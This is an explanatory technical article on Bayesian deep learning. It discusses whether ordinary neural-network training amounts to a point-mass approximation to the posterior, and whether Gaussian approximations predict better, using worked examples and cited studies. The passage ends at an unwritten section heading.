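# Neural network training as a point-mass approximation to the Bayesian posterior, and whether Gaussian approximations improve generalisation

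## What does it mean to hold a belief about a network's weights?

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called weights. Training searches for weights that fit a set of examples and returns a single network. Many other settings of the weights would have fitted the examples just as well but would give different answers on some new inputs. Bayesian deep learning treats the choice among these settings as a matter of belief. It spreads probability over all possible settings and averages their predictions. Nobody can compute that distribution exactly for a large network, so researchers often approximate it with a normal (Gaussian) distribution. *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning* (Wilson, 2019) argues that even a poor Gaussian approximation should be preferable to ordinary training, which in Bayesian terms puts all belief on a single setting of the weights. Whether Gaussian approximations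 do improve predictions on new data has to be tested by experiment.

Networks that are equally accurate can still disagree on many individual inputs. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained the same image classifier fifty times on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, changing only the random seed. All fifty networks were about 75.9% accurate, with a standard deviation of roughly 0.1 percentage points. Yet on average, two of these networks gave different labels to 16% of the test photographs. On ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in varied settings and positions, pairs differed on 51%.

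Results on medical images are similar. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 50 networks for each pairing of a dataset with a network design, varying only the random starting weights of the last layer. Statistical tests on accuracy distinguished only two of the 1,000 networks in the main experiments from the best in their group. Yet the share of cases whose diagnosis depended on the choice of network ranged from 1.2% in one group trained on blood-cell images to 50% in one trained on breast ultrasounds. Such tests can miss real differences when there are few test data (accuracies in one ultrasound group were as much as 16% apart), so the 50% figure probably reflects disagreement among equally good networks as well as some networks that were worse.

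*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci et al., 2025) compared fifty language model training runs, ten seeds at each of five model sizes. Accuracy was mostly stable across seeds, but agreement on individual multiple-choice answers was only moderate, about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The models were small and got many questions wrong, and wrong answers leave more room to disagree.

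### How training picks one setting

A network's weights are arranged in layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the results and passes the sums through a simple nonlinear function. The last layer outputs a probability for each possible label in a classifier, or for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) in a language model. We write w for the list of all the weights, and p(y | x, w) for the probability that the network assigns to outcome y given input x.

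A loss is a number that measures how badly the network fits an example. The usual choice is −log p(y | x, w), the negative logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. A probability of 0.9 for the right label costs 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 costs 4.6. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) lowers the loss in small steps. At each step it takes a random batch of examples, computes the gradient (the direction in which the loss on that batch rises fastest) and moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction:

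w ← w − η ∇L(w)

Here L is the average loss on the batch and η, the learning rate, sets the length of the step.

Most large networks are now trained with refinements of SGD, the best known of which is Adam (Kingma and Ba, 2014). It keeps two running averages for every weight, one of the gradient and one of the squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second. Weights with small but steady gradients therefore still move at a useful pace. Weight decay separately shrinks every weight slightly towards zero at each step, which discourages large weights unless fitting the data requires them. Adam with this separate weight decay is called AdamW. It is the standard optimiser for language models, though the newer Muon now competes with it.

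The optimiser partly determines where training ends up. Dereich, Do and colleagues (2025) proved in *Adam symmetry theorem* that on a class of very simple problems, each with a single best answer, Adam converges to that answer only if the data are symmetrically distributed. Plain SGD reaches it either way. In a large network, which has many good weight settings, the outcome also depends on the starting weights and the order of the examples.

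### Bayes' rule and the model average

Bayes' rule takes the same network and data and gives a distribution over weights. With D for the training data, it reads:

p(w | D) = p(D | w) p(w) / p(D)

The prior, p(w), describes belief about the weights before seeing the data, and is commonly a broad Gaussian centred on zero. The likelihood, p(D | w), is the probability of the data given the weights, and its negative logarithm is the training loss summed over the examples. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood and dividing by p(D) gives the posterior, p(w | D), which describes belief about the weights after seeing the data. Dividing by p(D) makes the posterior integrate to one, but p(D) is the hard part to compute because it is an integral of p(D | w) p(w) over every possible setting of the weights. Papamarkou, Skoularidou and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that this computational difficulty,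 rather than any lack of need, has kept Bayesian methods outside the mainstream of deep learning.

Hardly anyone has an opinion about the value of a single weight. Wilson argues that the beliefs that matter are about functions. A vague prior over weights, combined with a particular network design, makes some functions much more probable than others before any training. Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, checked this on handwritten digits by drawing random weights for a small image network. Even without training, the outputs were more alike for two pictures of the same digit than for pictures of different digits. This is fair evidence that a prior over weights contains some sensible information, although it leaves open whether that information is good enough. Wilson also makes explicit that Bayesian averaging over weights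 assumes that one setting of the weights is correct and that the probabilities express ignorance of which one.

To predict, a Bayesian uses the whole posterior. The probabilities that a model gives to the outcomes for a new input form its predictive distribution, and the Bayesian model average is the predictive distribution that comes from weighing all settings by their posterior probability:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

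The left side is the probability of outcome y for a new input x, given the data but no particular weights. On the right, p(y | x, w) is the prediction of one network, p(w | D) is how much that prediction counts, and the integral adds up their products over every setting of the weights. No one can evaluate this integral exactly for a large network, so the usual method is to draw several settings from the posterior, or from an approximation to it, and take the unweighted average of their predictions.

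A network with two weights can show what the average does. Suppose it uses colour (+1 for red, −1 for green) and shape (+1 for round, −1 for long) to judge whether a fruit is an apple. It gives "apple" the probability σ(w₁ × colour + w₂ × shape), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability. The training data are one red, round apple and one green, long fruit that is not an apple. Setting A, with weights (4, 0), uses only colour, and setting B, with weights (0, 4), uses only shape. Both give probability 0.982 to each correct label, so they fit the data equally well. If A and B are the only candidates and have equal prior probability, each has a posterior probability of one half.

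A new fruit is red and long. Setting A gives "apple" a probability of 0.982 and setting B gives it 0.018. The model average is ½ × 0.982 + ½ × 0.018 = 0.5. Someone who had kept only A would have been almost certain that the fruit was an apple, just because training happened to stop at A.

Suppose the fruit turns out not to be an apple. Bayes' rule multiplies the half of the belief on A by 0.018 and the half on B by 0.982, the probabilities A and B assigned to that outcome. After rescaling, B has 98.2% of the belief, and the average probability of "apple" for the next red, long fruit is 0.035.

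### Uncertainty about weights and noise in the data

The doubt in the fruit example was about the weights, which the literature calls epistemic uncertainty, and a single observation removed most of it. More observations do not remove aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise in the data. If half of all red, long fruit are apples and nothing in the colour or shape reveals which, the correct probability of an apple stays at 0.5 however many examples one collects.

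A single prediction cannot show which of the two produced it. The weights (2, 2), which the example left out, fit both training fruits as well as A and B do, and they also give 0.5 for a red, long fruit. But a person who kept only that setting would still predict 0.5 after ten such fruits in a row turned out not to be apples. One can detect doubt about the weights only by comparing several settings that fit the data and finding that their predictions disagree.

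D'Amour and colleagues give a more serious example, a simulated epidemic with no noise. Their model has two unknowns, the transmission rate and how long people stay infectious. In the early weeks, infections grow at a rate that depends only on a combination of the two. Many pairs of values therefore fit the early counts equally well, but their forecasts of the peak differ by orders of magnitude. All of this spread comes from uncertainty about the parameters, which counts from later in the epidemic would reduce.

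### Gaussians, divergence and curvature

A Gaussian over many weights has a mean for each weight and a covariance matrix, which describes how far each weight may vary and how pairs of weights vary together. For a million weights, the full matrix has about 500 billion distinct entries, too many to store in practice. A diagonal Gaussian keeps only the million variances from this matrix and treats the weights as independent. It therefore cannot represent trade-offs between weights, even in the fruit example, where the two training fruits constrain only the sum w₁ + w₂, so a higher value of one weight makes up for a lower value of the other.

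The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a distribution q is from a distribution p:

KL(q ‖ p) = ∫ q(w) log [q(w) / p(w)] dw

KL(q ‖ p) is zero when q and p are identical and positive otherwise. It is measured in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. For two Gaussians with variance one, the divergence is half a nat if their means are one unit apart and two nats if they are two units apart. The measure is not symmetric, because it becomes very large if q puts probability where p has almost none, but increases little if q leaves out regions that p covers.

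Curvature is how steeply the loss rises around a setting of the weights. If a single weight is at a minimum of the loss, moving it by δ raises the loss by about ½hδ², where h is the second derivative. Moving it by 0.1 therefore raises the loss by about 0.5 if h is 100, but only 0.005 if h is 1. For many weights, the second derivatives form a matrix called the Hessian. The data determine the weights closely in directions where the loss rises steeply, but a wide range of values fits almost equally well in directions where it is nearly flat.

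### What counts as better generalisation

Generalisation is how well a network predicts on data not used in its training. Useful measures for comparing a single network with a Gaussian include accuracy and log loss. Accuracy is the share of cases in which the label with the highest probability is correct. Log loss is the average of −log p over the test cases, where p is the probability assigned to the correct label, so confident correct predictions lower it and confident mistakes raise it sharply.

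For language models, researchers often report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the log loss. A small model in *Three-Phase Transformer* (2026) reached a log loss of 2.624, or a perplexity of 13.79, which is roughly the uncertainty of choosing among fourteen equally likely tokens. Five runs that differed only in their starting weights ranged from 13.79 to 13.90, so a 0.05 improvement in perplexity from a single run at that scale would not be evidence of a better method.

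Calibration error is the average gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy, calculated over groups of predictions with similar stated confidence. If a network is right on 70% of the predictions it makes with 90% confidence, the gap for that group is 20 percentage points. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (Arbel, Pitas and colleagues, 2023) points out that a classifier has a calibration error of zero if it ignores its input and always assigns each class a probability equal to its overall frequency. A low calibration error therefore means little without the accuracy or log loss.

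All three measures can be computed on new data like the training data, or on data from a shifted distribution, such as blurred photographs or images from a new camera. Good results on the first kind of data do not guarantee good results on shifted data. When D'Amour and colleagues heavily pixelated the ImageNet photographs, the average accuracy of their fifty networks fell from 75.9% to 19.7%. The standard deviation of accuracy across networks rose from about 0.1 to 2.4 percentage points, and a network's accuracy on clean images barely predicted its accuracy on corrupted ones.

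The measures can also disagree on the same test. If A and B are equally likely to be right about the red, long fruit, picking one at random gives an expected log loss of 2.02, because the pick is confidently wrong half the time. Averaging their predictions gives 0.69. Accuracy is 50% either way. Arbel and colleagues report a similar pattern in real comparisons, where Bayesian methods fairly consistently improve calibration over single networks and often improve log loss, but improve accuracy less consistently. The calibration gains can become marginal after a simple rescaling of the single network's output probabilities.

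The choice of test data can also reverse a ranking. In *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, Li, Gai and colleagues (2026) trained language models with either Muon or AdamW, then trained them further on narrower tasks. Muon consistently gave the lower loss in the initial training. But once the initial data were plentiful enough, the AdamW models reached a lower loss on the new task after the further training and lost less of what they had learned before.

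## In what sense does minimising a loss put all belief on one point?

Ordinary training lowers a loss, usually with a penalty on large weights, and returns the final weights without representing any beliefs explicitly. But the usual losses are negative log probabilities, so minimising them is the same calculation as searching for the highest point of a posterior. Replacing the whole posterior with that single point makes the Bayesian model average exactly equal to the ordinary network's prediction. This equivalence depends on assumptions about the loss, the scale on which the weights are measured, and the optimiser, and real training often departs from those assumptions.

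### From a loss to a posterior

Taking the logarithm of Bayes' rule and changing the sign gives

−log p(w | D) = −log p(D | w) − log p(w) + log p(D)

The last term does not depend on w, so the weights with the highest posterior density are those that minimise the sum of the other two terms. These weights are called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate.

The term −log p(D | w) is the training loss summed over the examples, provided that they are independent given the weights. For a classifier it is known as the cross-entropy loss. A network that predicts a number needs an assumption about noise. Suppose that the target t equals the network's output f(x, w) plus Gaussian noise with variance v. Then

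−log p(t | x, w) = (t − f(x, w))² / (2v) + constant

and minimising the squared error maximises the likelihood.

The term −log p(w) is the penalty. If the prior for each weight is a Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation s, this term equals ‖w‖²/(2s²) plus a constant, where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. Its gradient is w/s², so the penalty shrinks every weight by a fixed fraction at each step of SGD, which is weight decay.

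The penalty in a training script therefore implies a prior. Suppose there are N = 50,000 examples and the script minimises the mean loss plus (0.0005/2)‖w‖². Multiplying everything by N leaves the minimum in the same place and turns the mean loss into the sum used in Bayes' rule. The penalty becomes (25/2)‖w‖². Setting this equal to ‖w‖²/(2s²) gives 1/s² = 25, so s = 0.2. This is equivalent to believing before training, with about 95% confidence, that any given weight lies between −0.4 and 0.4.

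With five million examples and the same coefficient, the implied standard deviation would be 0.02. Keeping a customary penalty coefficient as the dataset grows therefore tightens the prior, which someone with a settled prior belief would have no reason to do. The conversion also assumes that the penalty is part of the loss. AdamW applies the penalty separately, so it doesn't generally settle at the minimum of the loss plus the penalty.

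Bishop (1995), in *Bayesian Methods for Neural Networks*, set out the derivation for squared error and arrived at the total

E(w) = (β/2) Σ (f(xₙ, w) − tₙ)² + (α/2) ‖w‖²

where β is one over the noise variance and α is one over the prior variance. The location of the minimum depends only on the ratio of α to β, but the width of the posterior depends on their size. Multiplying both by four leaves the minimum where it was and roughly halves the posterior's standard deviation around it. Two people could therefore train identical networks and still have reason to hold very different degrees of confidence in the weights.

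### A point mass in the model average

A point mass at ŵ, written δ(w − ŵ), is zero everywhere except at ŵ and still integrates to one. Putting it in place of the posterior gives

p(y | x, D) ≈ ∫ p(y | x, w) δ(w − ŵ) dw = p(y | x, ŵ)

The right-hand side is the prediction of one network with weights ŵ. In the fruit example, this corresponds to keeping only setting A.

Bishop reached the same formula by asking when the integral is easy. If the posterior is sharply peaked around its maximum, the network's prediction hardly changes over the weights that matter, and the prediction at the maximum is close to the average. Conventional training is then a specific approximation to the full Bayesian calculation. For regression, Bishop also worked out roughly what the approximation leaves out. If the posterior is a narrow Gaussian around the maximum, the variance of a prediction is

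1/β + gᵀA⁻¹g

where g is the gradient of the network's output with respect to the weights and A is the Hessian of E. The term 1/β is the noise in the data, and the other term comes from uncertainty about the weights. A point mass keeps only the noise. That does no harm with unlimited data, because the weight term then shrinks to zero, but the same report notes that a real network's posterior typically has many local maxima.

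About 25 years later, Wilson wrote the point mass explicitly and concluded that even a poor Gaussian should be preferable. Wilson also says that MAP estimation is "not at all Bayesian", which is compatible with describing it as a point mass. A point mass in the integral does reproduce the ordinary prediction, but for Wilson a Bayesian method is defined by averaging over weights, and an optimiser doesn't average, even when its objective contains a prior. The difference is clear with a flat prior, which favours no setting of the weights. It doesn't affect where the maximum lies, but it can strongly affect an average, because the average includes every setting that the prior allows.

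### The peak depends on the coordinates

A probability density is an amount of probability per unit of length, so it changes when someone measures the same quantity on a different scale. Suppose that belief about a single weight w is a standard normal distribution, with its peak at w = 0. Now let the program store u = exp(w) instead. The density of u is the density of w divided by u, and its logarithm, written in terms of w, is

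−w − w²/2 + constant

This density is highest at w = −1, where u is about 0.37. The belief is the same as before. The probability that w lies between −1 and 0 is 34%, and so is the probability that u lies between 0.37 and 1. But the exponential shrinks short intervals near w = −1 to about 37% of their length and leaves those near w = 0 almost unchanged. The same probability in a shorter interval means a higher density.

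In *Should We Learn Most Likely Functions or Parameters?*, Qiu, Rudner and colleagues (2023) built a small regression model whose curve has two bumps, with heights given by the exponentials of two weights. The most probable weights and the most probable function gave clearly different curves. The paper also shows that, for any model, a suitable change of coordinates can turn any setting of the weights into the MAP estimate.

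Relabelling the weights does not change which network minimises a given loss, because a loss assigns a number to each network and is not a density. It can change whether that network is also the most probable setting, so being the "most probable weights" is a weak reason to prefer it. The model average does not have this problem, because it depends on the probabilities of regions, which stay the same. Wilson makes a similar point in defence of vague priors, and adds that regularisers and optimisers also depend on the choice of coordinates. The defence works only if one transforms the prior to the new coordinates, because a prior that is flat in w is not flat in exp(w).

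One possible fix is to look for the most probable function instead, which Qiu and colleagues also tried. In most neural networks, the density over functions becomes infinite at certain settings whatever the data, such as where two hidden units have identical weights, so that swapping them changes nothing. A smoothed version of the method avoids these points. It had a lower error than ordinary MAP training on seven of eight small regression datasets, though some of the differences were smaller than the standard error. Across their neural-network experiments, ordinary training was often as accurate, but the smoothed method tended to be better calibrated. The most probable function is also not always closer to the Bayesian model average. In the two-bump model, it was closer only when the prior was wide.

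### Training need not end at a peak

Some losses have no minimum. In the fruit example, doubling setting A from (4, 0) to (8, 0) cuts the loss on each training fruit from 0.018 to 0.0003, and larger weights cut it further. Peleg and Hein (2024) note in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* that the same is true of networks built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Once such a network classifies every training example correctly, scaling up the weights of any layer drives the cross-entropy towards zero without changing the predicted labels. Without weight decay there is then no finite MAP estimate, and the size of the final weights depends on when training stops.

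Weight decay gives the posterior a finite peak, but the optimiser takes a limited number of noisy steps towards it, and engineers often stop training when the loss on held-out data no longer improves. Runs with different random seeds end in different places. If the end points of many runs are distributed like the posterior, a trained network is more like a random draw from the posterior than like its peak. In a large network, a typical draw is far from the peak. For a Gaussian posterior over a million independent weights, the distance is about 1,000 standard deviations.

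Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2021), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, made this comparison for functions rather than weights. Their main experiment used a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units, trained on 10,000 images to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones. They defined a function as a network's list of labels for 100 test images, so about 10³⁰ functions were possible. They trained a million networks from random starting weights, stopped each one after the first pass through the data that left no training errors, and counted how often each function appeared.

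The Bayesian prior was the distribution of functions that random starting weights produce. Drawing random weights until a network happened to fit 10,000 images was infeasible, so Mingard and colleagues used a Gaussian process, which is the limit of an infinitely wide network. In that limit, the outputs for any set of inputs follow a joint Gaussian, which, with squared-error loss, let them draw a million samples directly from the posterior.

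The two sets of functions largely coincided. The 913 functions in both sets accounted for 97.70% of the trained networks and 99.96% of the posterior samples. In each distribution, a few tens of functions made up 90% of the probability. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the posterior samples. Mingard and colleagues found broadly similar agreement for Adam and several other optimisers, for convolutional networks on pictures of clothing and for a recurrent network on film reviews. The match was often looser with cross-entropy loss, where estimating the posterior required a further approximation. The match became closer as the number of training images rose from 1,000 to 20,000.

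This is good evidence of a resemblance, but the task was easy. Both methods misclassified about 2% of images, and errors on different images were close to independent, so much of the agreement probably comes from the same few images being difficult for both. A follow-up, *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023), again found the two sets of probabilities close for extremely wide networks with squared-error loss, which is also the setting where the Gaussian process is most accurate.

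### How far the resemblance goes

Peleg and Hein object that the Gaussian process describes infinitely wide networks and so does not apply to practical ones. They drew random weights for a small convolutional network and kept only the draws that classified all the training images correctly. This is feasible only for tiny training sets, and their main comparison used 16 images of zeros and sevens. The 2,000 networks they kept classified about 83% of test images correctly, compared with 96.3% for networks trained by SGD from conventional starting weights.

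An earlier study had found hardly any difference between SGD and random sampling. Peleg and Hein trace this to starting weights that were too large. Large weights make the loss very small as soon as the network classifies the training examples correctly, so the gradients almost vanish and SGD stops improving. SGD started this way reached only 83.6% test accuracy. When they started SGD from randomly sampled networks that already fitted the data, it improved test accuracy in almost every case. With 16 examples, SGD is clearly biased towards some of the networks that fit the data, and a typical posterior draw generalises much worse than a trained network.

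Differences in training set size may explain why these results conflict. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, point out that the experiments used datasets of very different sizes. They studied intermediate sizes with binary networks, for which a method from statistical physics can estimate how many weight settings reach each combination of training and test accuracy. Across several network designs and datasets, the advantage of gradient training over random sampling generally shrank as the training set grew.

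SGD can resemble the posterior in the functions it produces without resembling it in weights. *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) derives the exact distribution that SGD settles into for one class of models, and finds that it lies on a one-dimensional line in weight space. The posterior spreads over the whole space, so the KL divergence between them is infinite in either direction. SGD's path therefore can't be treated as a faithful sample of weights from the posterior in those models. But this is a strict test, because a distribution confined to a line could still produce every function as often as the posterior does.

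Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, think it "likely false" that training real networks samples from the posterior, partly because SGD's end points do not follow the posterior density within a single low-loss region whose curvature differs between directions. They find it more plausible that the chance of ending in a given region is proportional to that region's prior probability. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) reports something similar on a toy dataset. SGD ended in one cluster of solutions more often than an approximate posterior would, but the proportions nearly matched after an adjustment with one tunable parameter, which is weaker evidence than a match without adjustment.

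No one can check this on a language model by drawing random weights, because a match is too unlikely. Scherlis and Belrose estimate a probability of about one in 10 to the power of 360 million that random starting weights would behave almost exactly like the trained Pythia 31M, a very small language model. For now, "one draw from the posterior" seems a fair description of the functions that wide networks learn on easy tasks with thousands of examples, but a poor one when there are very few examples.

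Predicting with a single trained network means using a point mass, whether that network is a peak of the posterior or a draw from it. In the fruit example, choosing A or B at random was a single draw from the posterior, and it had a much higher expected log loss than averaging the two.

### Losses that are not likelihoods

The MAP reading also requires exp(−loss) to be a probability for each possible outcome, and for some losses it is not. The hinge loss, used for two-class problems, is max(0, 1 − yf), where y is +1 or −1 and f is the network's output. Adding exp(−loss) for the two labels gives 0.74 when f = 0 and 1.05 when f = 2. Because the total varies with f, no constant factor can turn these values into probabilities.

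When the loss is not a negative log-likelihood, one can still multiply the prior by exp(−loss) and rescale the result so that it integrates to one. *The Bayesian Learning Rule* (Khan and Rue, 2021) calls this a generalised posterior, and minimising the loss plus the penalty finds its peak. But its width is partly arbitrary, because doubling a hinge loss narrows the distribution even though it only changes the units of the loss. Doubling a log-likelihood also changes the assumptions about the data.

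### Gradient descent as a Gaussian of fixed width

Khan and Rue also offer a different account of what ordinary training approximates. They start from the fact that Bayes' rule is the solution to an optimisation problem. Let L(w) be the total loss including the penalty, and let q be any distribution over the weights. The posterior, or generalised posterior, is the q that minimises

E_q[L(w)] − H(q)

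where E_q[L(w)] is the average loss over weights drawn from q, and H(q) is the entropy, which measures how spread out q is. The average loss favours weights that fit the data, and the entropy term favours a wide distribution.

A literal point mass fails by this standard. Each tenfold narrowing of a Gaussian lowers its entropy by 2.3 nats per weight, without limit, so a point mass has an entropy of minus infinity. This makes the objective infinite wherever the point is, so it cannot be used to rank one point above another. Khan and Rue call the use of a point mass here "fundamentally flawed". A point mass can still be substituted into the model average, which needs no entropy, but that substitution does not explain why training should choose one point over another.

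Their alternative is a Gaussian with an adjustable mean m and a fixed covariance. They set the covariance to the identity matrix for simplicity, and another fixed width would only rescale the steps. The entropy of such a Gaussian is constant, so only the average loss matters, and their learning rule becomes

m ← m − ρ ∇ₘ E_q[L(w)]

where ρ is the step size. This is gradient descent on the loss averaged over the Gaussian. Replacing that average with the loss at the mean gives

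m ← m − ρ ∇L(m)

which is ordinary gradient descent. Khan (2025), in *Information Geometry of Variational Bayes*, applies the same replacement to a Gaussian whose covariance can also change. With a step size of one, the result is Newton's method, which divides the gradient by the curvature.

On this account, ordinary training has a spread of belief around the current weights but never uses it in the calculation. This reinterprets a known algorithm, so it cannot explain why the algorithm works, and Khan and Rue say they do not claim it does. It does show that gradient descent leaves out averaging the loss over that spread. For a single weight where the loss has second derivative h, the average loss over a Gaussian with standard deviation s exceeds the loss at its mean by about ½hs². Averaging would therefore favour a flat minimum over an equally deep but sharp one, while gradient descent treats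 the two alike. Khan and Rue infer that keeping the average should give better results than gradient descent. The IVON algorithm approximates the average by computing each gradient at a random draw from the Gaussian.

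## Why might one Gaussian beat a point when the posterior has many peaks?

Wilson describes ordinary training as a point mass and argues that many imperfect alternatives "will be preferable", including "impoverished Gaussian posterior approximations", "even if the posterior or likelihood are actually highly non-Gaussian and multimodal". The claim is only that a point does worse than a Gaussian, not that a Gaussian describes the posterior well. Wilson's note, written to answer what its web version calls "recent misunderstandings around Bayesian deep learning", contains no experiment on this point, so the claim depends on the argument's premises.

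### What has to be true

Wilson grants, as Bishop did, that a point may be good enough if the posterior has a sharp peak. The case for improving on a point therefore depends on the posterior being broad. Wilson expects this in large networks because the likelihood does not strongly favour any one setting of the weights.

For a Gaussian to beat a point, the weights it covers must give different predictions, so a broad posterior is not enough. Wilson and Izmailov concede that a point is adequate when the posterior is sharp and predictions hardly vary where it has mass. Both papers also rely on the unstated premise that the Gaussian puts its probability on weights the posterior favours, since a wide Gaussian in the wrong place averages over bad networks.

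There is good evidence that the posterior is broad in some directions. In *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, Kobialka, Kolb and colleagues (2026) studied networks with more hidden units than the task requires. In these networks, small changes to the weights in some directions leave every training prediction unchanged. The data don't constrain those directions, so a Gaussian approximation to the posterior is exactly as wide there as the prior. When they drew millions of posterior samples for small networks, the weights in the middle layers followed distributions close to the prior, while weights in the first and last layers often had narrow distributions or several peaks.

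Their simplest example shows why breadth doesn't guarantee the other premises. The network multiplies its input by a sum of M products, each of two weights. The data fix the sum at about 1, and the sum determines every prediction. Yet as M grows, the posterior variance of each weight approaches its prior variance. This variation only changes how the weights make up the same sum, so averaging over it changes no prediction.

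A diagonal Gaussian could give every weight in this network its correct mean and variance and still fit the data badly. With 100 products and a prior variance of 1, drawing the weights independently gives a sum with mean zero and standard deviation 10, but the sum should be close to 1. In the posterior, slight dependences among many weights keep the sum close to 1, and the diagonal Gaussian discards these dependences.

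It is less certain whether nearby weights predict differently. Wilson cites evidence of large valleys in the loss, along which networks fit the data well but disagree on test inputs. But Wilson and Izmailov sketch a posterior with several peaks in which predictions vary little within a peak and a lot between peaks. Both could be right if the valleys are long and winding and a Gaussian covers only a short stretch of one. In that case, a single Gaussian would improve somewhat on a point, but less than a method that covers several peaks, such as a deep ensemble.

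### The comparison in weight space

KL divergence seems to make the case for the Gaussian very easily. Suppose that the posterior for one weight is a standard normal distribution, and approximate it with a Gaussian that has the same centre and standard deviation s. The divergence is

KL(q ‖ p) = (s² − 1 − ln s²) / 2

This is 0 nats at s = 1, 1.81 at s = 0.1 and 4.11 at s = 0.01. It grows without limit as the Gaussian narrows, so it is infinite for a point. It also grows when the Gaussian is too wide, reaching 0.81 nats at s = 2 and 47 at s = 10.

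Missing some peaks increases the divergence much less than having no width does. Suppose the posterior has K equal peaks, too far apart to overlap, and a Gaussian matches one of them exactly. That peak holds only 1/K of the posterior's probability, so the Gaussian's density is K times the posterior's wherever the Gaussian has appreciable probability. The logarithm of this ratio is ln K throughout that region, so the divergence is also ln K. *Towards Improved Variational Inference for Deep Bayesian Models* (Ober, 2024) gives the same result. The divergence is 0.69 nats if the Gaussian misses one of two peaks, and 13.8 nats if it misses all but one of a million.

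On this measure a Gaussian on one peak is always better than a point, but the measure favours Gaussians too easily. A Gaussian of the correct width centred 100 standard deviations from the peak has a divergence of 5,000 nats. Its predictions could be absurd, yet it still scores better than a point placed exactly on the peak, whose divergence is infinite. A Gaussian of width 0.01 on the peak has a divergence of only 4.11 nats, although it predicts almost exactly what the point predicts.

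Wilson argues in the note that accurate prediction requires only the network weights that contribute most to the average over the posterior, not samples from the posterior or a faithful approximation to it. This argument does not rely on KL divergence and is a better basis for the claim, but it means that the Gaussian and the point have to be compared on their predictions.

### Most of the peaks are copies

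Many of the posterior's peaks are the same network with its hidden units in a different order, so having many peaks is a less serious problem for a single Gaussian than it sounds. Swapping two hidden units in a layer, along with all the weights into and out of them, doesn't change the function the network computes. A layer of 10 units has 3,628,800 possible orders, and two such layers have about 13 trillion combined.

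Gelberg, van der Ouderaa and colleagues (2024) show in *Variational Inference Failures Under Model Symmetries* that all these copies have the same posterior density if they have the same prior density, as they do under the usual Gaussian prior. *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2023) illustrates this with 10,000 trained networks that have two hidden units each. The main peak appears twice in the estimated posterior of their output weights.

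Ignoring the copies increases the KL divergence by ln 3,628,800, or 15.1 nats, for 10 units. For a layer of 1,000 units between 784 inputs and 10 outputs, the increase is about 5,900 nats, but that network has 794,000 weights, so this is less than 0.01 nats per weight. Making the Gaussian 10% too narrow for every weight would increase the divergence slightly more.

Gelberg and colleagues consider a distribution that places a copy of the Gaussian on every equivalent peak. It gives the same predictions as the single Gaussian, because one can sample from it by drawing from the single Gaussian and then shuffling the hidden units at random, which does not change the network's function. The same is true of copies of a point, so the equivalent peaks are not a reason to prefer the Gaussian or to reject it.

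Only peaks that compute different functions matter, like settings A and B in the fruit example, and there may be far fewer of these than peaks overall. Kobialka and colleagues averaged predictions over sampler runs from different starting points, for a small fully connected network and a small convolutional one. Prediction quality levelled off after about 10 to 20 runs.

### A prediction with two different peaks

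A model with one weight w is enough to compare a point with a Gaussian. Let the probability of "yes" be Φ(w), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal, so Φ(0) = 0.5 and Φ(2) = 0.977. Suppose the posterior is an equal mixture of N(2, 1) and N(−1, 1), where N(m, s²) is a Gaussian with mean m and variance s². Then "yes" is likely at the peak near w = 2 and unlikely at the peak near w = −1.

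The average of Φ(w) over a Gaussian N(m, s²) has an exact formula, which *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Classification with Gaussian Processes* (2019) gives in a slightly more general form:

Φ(m / √(1 + s²))

The formula holds because Φ(w) is the probability that a standard normal variable z is less than w. If w is Gaussian with mean m and variance s², then z − w is Gaussian with mean −m and variance 1 + s², and the formula is the probability that z − w is negative.

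The average is Φ(2/√2) = 0.921 for the part at 2 and Φ(−1/√2) = 0.240 for the part at −1. The Bayesian model average is halfway between them, at 0.581. If the posterior correctly describes what one knows, "yes" will be right 58.1% of the time, so we can calculate the expected log loss of each approximation.

| Approximation | Probability of "yes" | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Exact average | 0.581 | 0.680 |
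| Gaussian with the overall mean and variance | 0.596 | 0.681 |
| Gaussian on the peak at −1 | 0.240 | 0.944 |
| Gaussian on the peak at 2 | 0.921 | 1.11 |
| Point at −1 | 0.159 | 1.14 |
| Point at 2 | 0.977 | 1.60 |

Whichever peak training finds, a Gaussian there does better than a point, even though both ignore half of the posterior. The Gaussian gains when the prediction is wrong. When the answer is "no", a point at 2 has a loss of 3.78 and the Gaussian 2.54. When the answer is "yes", the Gaussian's loss is higher, but only by 0.06. The Gaussian also leaves out the other peak, but its predictions are less confident, which partly limits the loss from that omission.

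The Gaussian has this advantage only when w is uncertain. If w were known to be 2, "yes" would be right 97.7% of the time, and the point would have a lower expected loss than the Gaussian (0.109 against 0.138). The next section covers cases where a Gaussian does worse than a point.

Position can also matter more than width. A point at 0.5, midway between the peaks, gives "yes" a probability of 0.691 and has an expected loss of 0.707, lower than that of a Gaussian on either peak. But training would not stop there, because the posterior density at 0.5 is lower than at the peaks.

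### What lies between the peaks

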